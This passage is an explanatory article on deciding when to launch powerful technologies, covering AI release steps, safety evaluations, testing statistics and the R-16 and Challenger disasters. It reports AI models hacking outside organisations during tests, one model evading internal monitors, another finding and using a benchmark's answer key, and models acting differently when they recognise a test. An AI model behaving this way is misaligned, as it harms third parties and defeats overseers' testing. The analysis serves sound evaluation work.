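# Secrecy, national-security demands and safety checks in deciding when to launch powerful technologies

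## What a launch decision involves

A launch decision is the choice to expose people or outside systems to a new technology for the first time. The technology can be a bomb, a rocket, a software update or an AI model. The launch can be a test firing, a company's own use of its product, access for a few customers or release to the public. Before any of these, engineers run safety checks, which are tests, calculations and reviews meant to find serious faults. Whoever makes the decision often has to do so while a serious fault may still be undiscovered and while someone else wants the launch to happen immediately, be kept secret or be stopped.

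Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face launch decisions several times a year, and they publish enough for an outsider to follow a single case. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a useful example because OpenAI held back parts of it during the process. OpenAI described that process in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, and then in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). System cards are developers' published reports on their models' capabilities, tests and risks.

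### From training to public release

An AI model usually goes through five steps. Each tends to expose more people to the model than the one before, and each is harder to reverse.

| Step | Whom it exposes | What the developer can still undo | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody outside, if the isolation holds | Nearly everything, by halting the run | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held a large run until 28 August |
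| Testing | Outside systems, if the isolation fails | The test, but not a break-in | Experts had the model attack a hardened browser and operating system |
| Internal deployment (the developer's own use) | Staff, company systems and whatever those connect to | Access, but not work the model has already done | Alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use |
| Limited access | Selected organisations and their networks | Access, but not what users have already learned | A small group of testers got the advanced cyber capabilities first |
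| Public release | Anyone, including people who never use the model | Access, if the model runs only on the developer's servers | Began on 3 September |

A developer may still be able to withdraw a technology late in the launch sequence. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took two new models offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive. Anthropic could do so because it controlled access to them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, cannot withdraw the model, because anyone may have kept a copy.

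A test can itself be a launch, as was plain with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 1945, and became clear with AI models in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the AI incidents by date. OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration for letting its model reach the internet during a cybersecurity test. Google did not disclose three May break-ins by its Gemini model until the Wall Street Journal asked. These counts rest largely on the companies' own searches of their records, so the true number may well be higher.

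Internal deployment draws the least outside attention of the five. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate their own AI research, with limited external oversight. They want developers to disclose what these models can do, what staff use them for, which protections are in place and who governs their use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that a pharmaceutical company must send trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing, whereas the public has nothing to react to when a developer uses an AI model internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that some models are never released, so a rule that applies only at public release would miss them.

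The developers now concede much of this. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* cites an Axios report of November 2026 in which an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has since announced it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

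### What a developer checks

Pre-deployment evaluation is the usual name for tests of a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before release, whether the developer or an outsider runs them. Capability tests measure how much harm a model could do if nothing held it back. Developers compare the results with thresholds that they have written down in advance. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for severe risks, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

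- It can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

No single test settles whether a model meets such a definition. In August, OpenAI reported that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building exploits from known flaws, but a perfect score may only mean that the answers were in the training data. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well on those too, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported.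 Human experts then directed it at a hardened browser, where it built an attack that escaped the browser's isolation and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold only after all these tests.

Checks that need people cost more than automated ones, and developers leave some of them out. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists four sources of evidence: automated evaluations, uplift trials (which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task), red-teaming by outside experts (who play the attacker), and third-party assessments. For the chemical and biological risks of Opus 5, Anthropic ran only automated evaluations, on several snapshots from training and on a version without harmlessness safeguards. Its reason was that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was still stronger in this field. Opus 5 nonetheless scored 0.59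 on a virology test on which experts average 0.221, and it reached what Anthropic calls a notable level on two longer virology tasks. Those scores did not delay the release, because Anthropic already assumed that models of this class could help a novice with known weapons and had protections in place for that case. This is a sensible way to use scarce expert time, but it means the safety case for the new model depends on the old model having been assessed correctly.

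Safeguards are the measures that stop a released model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests and add external safeguards, such as classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

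The 8.5% failure rate matters more than it seems because an attacker can try again. If the model had an independent 91.5% chance of refusing each attempt, it would refuse all ten of ten attempts only about 41% of the time (0.915 to the tenth power). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than that. OpenAI also ran tests in which automated attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes these only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. The jailbreak tests in the system card leave out the production classifiers, so the released product should be harder to break than those results imply.

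Developers also test whether a model does harm that no user asked for. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built "honeypots", bait targets placed beside a very hard task, to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the bait in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none. Six days after release, OpenAI amended the system card to add that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had already disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers instructed it to.

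Outside evaluators repeat or extend some of this work if they have enough time and access. They did not have enough of either with GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in the safeguards and that its own red-teaming confirmed the fix, but the UK's AI Security Institute could not run the tests to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may have worked, but the public had only OpenAI's word for it. Evaluators are also short of money. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require him to buy unpublished flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

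The system card brings the test results together. Publishing it lets third parties scrutinise the methods, which is useful because testers sometimes work under severe time pressure, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) observes. However, the card normally comes out with the model, so this scrutiny begins after people are already exposed to any risks the model poses. OpenAI was still correcting Astra's card on 22 September, when it replaced health-test scores that came from a misconfigured evaluation. Some regulatory frameworks also require developers to explain why they decided to release a system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes growing interest in "safety cases", which argue that a system is safe enough to release.

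### Who takes part

Engineers usually know most about the faults but seldom make the final decision. Their warnings can still influence it, as when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Executives make the decision and answer to investors for it. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Customers want new capabilities and dislike interruptions, and OpenAI warned them that Astra's extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. Customers also give companies a financial reason to launch. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

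Three government bodies recur in the AI cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that by May 2026 CAISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government, with a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects government communications, has had a formal role since June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order has the NSA's director decide which systems are "covered frontier models", those whose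 cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

The AI Safety Institute, which began under President Biden, became CAISI in June 2025, when the Commerce Department gave it a more commercial focus (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In autumn 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered the executive branch to drop the term "artificial intelligence".

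Neither testing centre is guaranteed access to a model. The American agreements are voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports in September that AISI would not get the two companies' new models to test. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined.

A launch can also expose people who were not consulted. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test that ended in an intrusion into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, about a week before OpenAI announced its source.

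### The pressures on the decision

Rivals and deadlines make it harder for developers to spend extra weeks on checking. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months, by Amodei's estimate in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Six more weeks of checking can therefore use up a large part of a developer's lead.

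Secrecy can improve security, but it also makes outside scrutiny harder. OpenAI privately reported the two new flaws that Astra had found to the software's maintainers so that they could repair the code before attackers learned of it. Classifying the threshold for covered frontier models similarly keeps adversaries from learning exactly what the government can test for. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the classification may limit transparency and lets the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, so outsiders can no longer check it for mistakes.

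Government demands can likewise speed up or delay a launch, and the June order contains both kinds. In its opening section, Trump promises to ensure that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats to the country. Its third section invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners receive it. Faster deployment can give a rural hospital or a local utility a tool for finding flaws before an attacker has an equivalent, but it can also cut short the checks on that tool. Waiting allows time for testing but leaves those same defenders without the tool. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. The company complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

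## How much more testing time finds

An extra week before a launch lets engineers repair known faults and look for others. The value of the repairs is fairly clear, but the search is harder to value because nobody knows beforehand whether there is anything to find. Simple arithmetic can still give a rough idea of what a given amount of testing can achieve and when more testing is no longer worth the delay.

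### The chance of seeing a rare fault

Suppose that a fault appears in a fraction p of uses, and that engineers run n independent trials that resemble those uses. Each trial misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n trials miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, 1,500 trials give a 78% chance of seeing it, 3,000 give 95% and 6,000 give 99.8%. Halving a test from 3,000 trials to 1,500 would keep most of the chance of finding the fault, but would raise the chance of missing it from 5% to 22%, more than a fourfold increase.

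In practice, testers do not know p, but they can use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit. If n trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that p, the failure rate, is below about 3/n. This limit is the value of p at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The rule suits samples larger than 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers.

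Doctors use the rule because a new treatment often looks safe in a small trial. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that every practising surgeon use it instead of assuming that a technique is safe if nothing has gone wrong yet. The rule also applies to the honeypot tests in which GPT-6 Astra never attacked the bait. If a developer runs 300 such tests and sees no attack, the true attack rate could still be as high as 1%.

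These limits matter much more once millions of people use a product. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a fault could still appear in almost one use in 1,000, and ten million uses would then produce nearly 10,000 failures. Testers would need 30 million such trials to bring the limit down to one in ten million. Aviation regulators face the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems on civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

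The rule of three gives an upper limit on a risk, so using it as a best guess tends to overstate the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug companies following regulatory guidance can overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial participant had. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. The rule shows what a test has ruled out, but estimating the expected harm from a launch requires a central estimate.

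Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. In general, the probability that it survives a further time t after a clean run of length t0 is t0/(t0 + t), so the odds are worse than even for any period longer than the test.

### The cheapest time to release

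Software engineers have studied when to stop testing since at least the 1970s. *Optimum release time for software systems based on reliability and cost criteria* (Okumoto and Goel, 1980) was the first to treat the release date as a matter of costs and benefits, according to *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005).

The Goel-Okumoto model starts with a program that contains an expected number of faults, a. Testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number that remain. If m(T) is the expected number found by day T, and b is the daily rate at which each remaining fault turns up, then:

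dm/dT = b(a − m)

With no faults found at the start, the solution is:

m(T) = a(1 − e^(−bT))

Testers find many faults early on and fewer each day as the supply runs down. To get from this curve to a release date, one needs three costs, which Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, set out. Fixing a fault costs c1 before release and c2 after it, and each day of testing costs c3, which can include the cost of being late. If people use the product for long enough to run into every remaining fault, the total is:

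C(T) = c1·m(T) + c2·[a − m(T)] + c3·T

One more day of testing finds about ab·e^(−bT) faults and saves c2 − c1 on each. Testing pays for itself until this daily saving falls to c3. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives the cheapest release date:

T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c2 − c1)/c3]

If a program has 100 faults, testing finds about 5% of the remaining faults each day (b = 0.05), and a fix costs 1 unit before release and 20 after, then testing saves about 95 units a day at the start. The best release date depends heavily on the cost of delay.

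| Cost of a day's delay | Cheapest length of testing | Faults found | Faults left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59 days | 95 | 5 |
| 20 | 31 days | 79 | 21 |
| 95 or more | None | 0 | 100 |

When the cost of delay quadruples, the testing period falls by almost half and the number of faults left quadruples. At the cheapest release date, that number is c3/[b(c2 − c1)], which does not depend on how many faults the program started with. A program that started with 200 would need 14 more days of testing but would still be released with five faults.

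The cost of a fault after release matters just as much. Huang and Lyu, drawing on work by Barry Boehm, put c2 at about ten times c1 for ordinary software. If each fault did 2,000 units of damage after release, the cheapest testing period at a delay cost of 5 would be 152 days, and the expected number of faults left would be 0.05. Awasthi and Chaudhary point out that a high enough c2 makes it best never to release the product, just as a high enough c3 makes it best not to test. Two people can therefore accept the same model and still disagree about a launch because they assign different costs to harm and delay.

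The release date with the lowest cost can be a bad one for anyone who needs the product to work. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) gives the model's formula for the chance that a program runs for a given period without failing. With five faults left after 59 days, users who use the program as heavily as the testers did would have less than a 2% chance of a first month without failures. That would be intolerable in a reactor, though it is tolerable if each failure costs 20.

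The mathematics also depends on some generous assumptions. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists two, that every fault has the same constant chance of appearing and that engineers repair each one instantly and perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the first assumption fails because faults that appear often get found early, so the ones that remain appear less and less often. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time between failures had reached 289 units after 6,380 units of testing. Nearly twelve times as much testing raised it to only 1,054, less than four times as high. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

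Engineers also do not know in advance how many faults a program contains. Huang and Lyu use records from two projects. Testers of a large database program removed 328 faults in 19 weeks, which was 92% of the 358 eventually found after much longer testing. Testers of a far smaller command-and-control program removed 136 faults in 21 weeks, but this was only 72% of the 188 found after three and a half years. At 21 weeks, such a team could easily have believed that it was nearly finished.

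*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) describes a method that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988, which treats testing as a series of decisions and stops at the point that minimises the expected loss. Unlike a fixed date calculated before testing starts, this method takes account of what the tests find, so a run of new faults is a reason to keep going even after the planned date. This is closer to what a careful developer would do, but it requires someone with the authority to postpone the date.

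### What a single delay is worth

Developers of frontier models rarely have a long record of faults from which to estimate a and b. They are more likely to ask whether one more test is worth the time. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that a model has a severe flaw and that an extra test would find the flaw 60% of the time. If releasing the model with the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000, and finding it in time would avoid that loss, the test is worth:

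0.05 × 0.60 × 1,000 = 30

If the delay costs 10, the expected benefit of waiting is three times the cost. The developer should therefore wait, even though there is a 97% chance that the test finds nothing. A clean result would not mean that the delay was a waste. The decision would change if the chance of a severe flaw were below about 1.7%, or if the test had less than a 20% chance of finding it. It could also change if a rival were about to launch.

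The developer can use the same method to decide when to stop testing. After a clean result, the chance of a severe flaw falls from 5% to about 2.1%. A second test of equal quality is then worth about 12, still more than the loss from delay. After two clean results, the chance is about 0.8% and a third test is worth only 5, so the developer should launch. These values hold only if each test covers places the earlier ones did not. Repeating the same test may find nothing new, in which case the second delay is worth nothing.

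The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If three-quarters of the damage would fall on people outside the company, and the company counts only its own share, the test is worth 7.5 to the company and it will launch immediately. That decision is correct from the company's point of view, but society as a whole would lose from it.

Waiting is more valuable when a launch is irreversible, because the developer cannot limit the damage afterwards. Suppose the developer can withdraw the model as soon as trouble appears, which keeps the loss to 200. The extra test is then worth only 6, less than the loss from the delay, so it makes sense to launch and watch closely. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the loss stays at 1,000.

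Another reason to wait before an irreversible launch is that new information may arrive during the delay, from outside researchers or from experience with similar products. A developer can act on such information after launch if it can still withdraw the product, but not if it has published the weights. Waiting usually leaves the developer free to launch later or not at all.

Delay can also do permanent harm. A safer launch next year does not help a patient who dies this year for lack of the drug. Any decision to delay should account for such losses, which can be large enough to justify launching early. The general point still holds, but irreversibility alone is not a sufficient argument for waiting.

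### What testing cannot establish

The estimates above require some idea of how likely a severe fault is, which tests cannot supply for very rare faults. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

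Tracking a program's improvement does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli took a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. They allow one exception, a system that receives only one input a month but that testers can run on each input in a tenth of a second, which would need just 16 days of testing. But testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. This is a familiar difficulty with AI agents, whose work on a single task can fill many pages.

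Ordinary testing of AI models is still useful, since no AI developer claims a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, but these results limit how much a test without failures can show about rare disasters. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could supplement testing and found that it helps less than one might hope. For example, a developer might argue that the same process has produced safe products before. If nothing was known about the process beforehand, ten successes in a row justify about a 92% expectation (11/12) that the next product will also succeed, provided that it resembles the earlier ones. That resemblance is doubtful for frontier models, because each new one is supposed to be more capable than the last.

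Layers of protection are also weaker than they appear. Suppose a model's refusals fail on 8.5% of jailbreak attempts and a classifier misses 10% of harmful requests. The combined failure rate is the product of the two, 0.85%, only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every version. Both the model and the classifier may likewise miss a harmful request written in an obscure code, so developers need to test the layers together.

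Late repairs are risky because they can add new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time. By that standard, the test results for GPT-5.5 from before OpenAI's fix gave little evidence about its safeguards afterward.

The formulas so far apply to accidental failures. An attacker looks for the one input that works and then uses it every time, so a flaw that ordinary users would hit once in a million tries can succeed on almost every try. For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to count hours of skilled effort than trials. Suppose that experts need 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak. A developer who tests for 200 hours has about an 18% chance of finding it, and doubling the hours raises this to 33%. If outsiders then spend 10,000 hours on the released model, they will almost certainly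 find it. Similarly, a bypass came to light after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. More testing before launch helps, but attackers will usually have more time than testers.

Some faults cannot be found by running the same test for longer. A one-hour test cannot reveal a flaw that appears only on the second day of continuous work, even if testers repeat it a thousand times. Nor can testing reveal a flaw that needs a tool or a language the testers never tried. In such cases p is zero during the test and above zero in use, so more time helps only if the testers use it to change what they test.

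### When a model recognises the test

AI models can also make a test unrepresentative by recognizing that it is a test and acting on that. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the oddly specific questions in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, that it was being tested. It then worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects this and similar cases from the developers' own publications.

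A model sometimes suspects a test without writing that down. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it suspected a test in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. In separate work, Anthropic's researchers examined models' internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in an evaluation of destructive coding. The figure was below 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to the research.

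Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the researchers found more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they introduced such reasoning. Training against covert behaviour also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

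The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the less testing time is worth. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 26% of the trials, 3,000 trials are equivalent to 2,220, and the chance of seeing the misbehaviour falls modestly, from 95% to 89%. If it recognises 90% of them, 3,000 trials are equivalent to only 300, and the chance falls to 26%. The danger is greatest if the tests for the worst behaviour are also the easiest to recognise, which seems plausible because they often involve unusual and dramatic situations.

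Running more trials of the same kind cannot show how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with an example of two models. One shows a behaviour every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. If a developer averages results over an equal mix of the two settings, both models score 50%, no matter how many trials it runs. In another hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, which is under the limit of 10%, but testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, so the real rate is 25%.

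Evidence from smaller models is more mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 open models and found that 24 could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance. The best scored 0.714 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and humans reach 0.819. When the researchers separated a prompt's format from its purpose, the best score fell to 0.622, which means that much of the apparent recognition came from spotting a typical benchmark layout.

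They also gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. The drop for graded requests fits the worry that tests make models look safer than they are, but the models were at least as cautious when told that the stakes were real. The results therefore don't simply show that models behave better under test. They also varied widely between models, and only 21 of 140 individual effects were statistically significant. Even the largest of these models are small compared with frontier models.

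A developer with an extra week for testing may learn more by running the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary work than by adding trials to an existing benchmark. If the model behaves the same way in both settings, the existing benchmark results become more credible. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, however, that some dangerous tasks have no realistic everyday version, so any difference between the model's behavior in testing and in use remains unknown for those tasks.

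## How deadlines and rivals shorten testing

Testing is usually the last stage before a launch, so delays in earlier stages shorten it if the release date is fixed. In the software example above, the cheapest plan was 59 days of testing, which left about 5 of the program's 100 faults. If the programmers finish 30 days late and the release date doesn't move, only 29 days remain for testing, and the program is released with about 23 faults. No one at the company has decided that meeting the date is worth the 18 extra faults.

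### What a fixed date changes

A team that is short of time can drop some checks or run them in parallel. Parallel checks do no harm if they are independent, but often the result of one should shape the next. An engineer who finds a cracked bracket would normally ask for a closer look at all similar brackets. If another team has already inspected and approved those brackets, somebody has to reopen that team's work, which is much harder to ask for in the last week before launch.

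As a fixed launch date approaches, the burden of proof also tends to shift. Launching becomes the default, and instead of its supporters having to show that the product is safe, anyone who objects has to show that it is dangerous. Suppose that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, a delay would do 10, and an engineer has reason to think that there is a 10% chance of disaster. The expected harm from launching is 100, so the team should wait, even though the engineer cannot prove that the product will fail when there is a 90% chance that it won't.

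People under time pressure may question bad results more than good ones. Suppose a test catches a flaw 60% of the time. If the team reruns the test only when it fails, and accepts a pass on the second attempt, it will catch the flaw only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), assuming the two runs are independent.

### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet Union developed the R-16 intercontinental ballistic missile in response to the American Atlas. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which draws on a history by the rocket designer Boris Chertok, gives July 1961 as the original target for the first launch. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces, promised to launch by 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the revolution. Work was ahead of schedule, but the new date still cut about eight months from the original plan.

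By 23 October, the missile stood fuelled on its pad at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan. Membranes kept the propellants out of the lines to the engines. Once these burst, the missile could stay fuelled for no more than two days, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. Several minutes after they burst, explosive devices on the valves of a first-stage engine fired by themselves, and then a power distribution unit failed. The crew now had new faults to understand and much less time before the deadline.

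The safe way to repair the missile was to drain it first. Aerospaceweb's *Nedelin Disaster* reports that Nedelin refused because this would delay the launch by at least several hours, and ordered the crew to make the repairs with the propellants on board. The anniversary was still two weeks away. The delay may have been longer than several hours, since a drained missile might have needed more work, but the account doesn't mention anyone comparing the delay with the risk. One general later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and that their superiors had refused.

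Repairs and launch preparations therefore went on together, with about 250 people close to a fully fuelled missile. On the evening of 24 October, a series of errors, including a wrong switch setting, started an upper-stage engine on the pad. The explosion killed Nedelin and nearly 100 others, according to Smithsonian Magazine, while The Space Review's *A mystery, wrapped in an enigma, surrounding an explosion* gives the toll only as dozens. The figures are uncertain partly because the Soviet government hid the accident and announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

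Nedelin had the authority to set the date, refuse the repair procedure and overrule objections. He stayed near the missile, so he evidently did not expect it to explode. Pressure to meet the date seems to have affected his judgement of the danger as well as his willingness to listen to others.

### The Challenger teleconference

The Challenger case is far better documented because the people involved testified under oath. The space shuttle broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal these joints. Since December 1982, NASA had classed the rings as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

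The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the day before the launch almost hour by hour. High winds had forced NASA to postpone the launch to 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected a low of 22°F (−6°C) overnight and about 26°F at launch. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C).

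Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, put its concerns to NASA in a teleconference that began in earnest at 8:45 p.m. One of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, explained that cold rubber is harder and moves into place more slowly, so the seal might close too late after ignition. He compared it to trying to fill a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. After the January 1985 flight, he had found jet-black grease along a 110-degree arc of one joint, a sign that gas had got past the first O-ring. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold January flight had been much worse, but he could not put a number on the risk. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber recovers its shape.

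Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Booster managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

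Thiokol asked for a five-minute break that lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went over the evidence again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. At about 11 p.m. the company told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching.

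Lund later explained his change of mind by saying that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". No engineer could have proved that. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that even a prediction that all the joints would fail would have been wrong, because five held the next day. If engineers must meet a standard of proof that even an accurate warning cannot meet, most of the launches they are right to worry about will go ahead.

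The information that could have settled the argument already existed in NASA's flight records. The managers looked at how damage varied with temperature, but only among flights that had damage. Those flights were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage, and the pattern became clear:

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
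|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, since the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, but it is still much stronger evidence than anything the managers considered. Anyone who had all the temperatures could have done the analysis in minutes.

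Writers disagree about whether the engineers had the temperature data they needed. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blamed them for poorly presenting what they knew. *Representation and Misrepresentation* calls this unfair and rejects the claim that they had the data. Boisjoly's testimony gives the engineers some support, at least on the rubber's recovery. If they lacked the data, even a day's delay would have been valuable for collecting it, even if the weather had stayed the same.

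Favourable results received less scrutiny. Mulloy cited two tests in which an O-ring sealed at 30°F, but these used a scaled test device rather than a real joint. He also cited 24 successful flights under the existing rules. That record is compatible with a failure rate of up to 12% (at 95% confidence), and all 24 flights had been warmer than the one planned. The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees below that of the next coldest launch, according to extracts from the Commission's report in the Los Angeles Times (1986).

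The officials with the final say did not know about the argument. Mulloy spoke to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, soon after the teleconference ended. They discussed the booster recovery ships and, briefly, the ice on the launch pad, but Mulloy did not mention Thiokol's concerns about the O-rings. The launch director testified that he would not have launched at that temperature if he had known of the recommendation. The Rogers Commission was surprised to find that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

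### Schedule pressure and accepted damage

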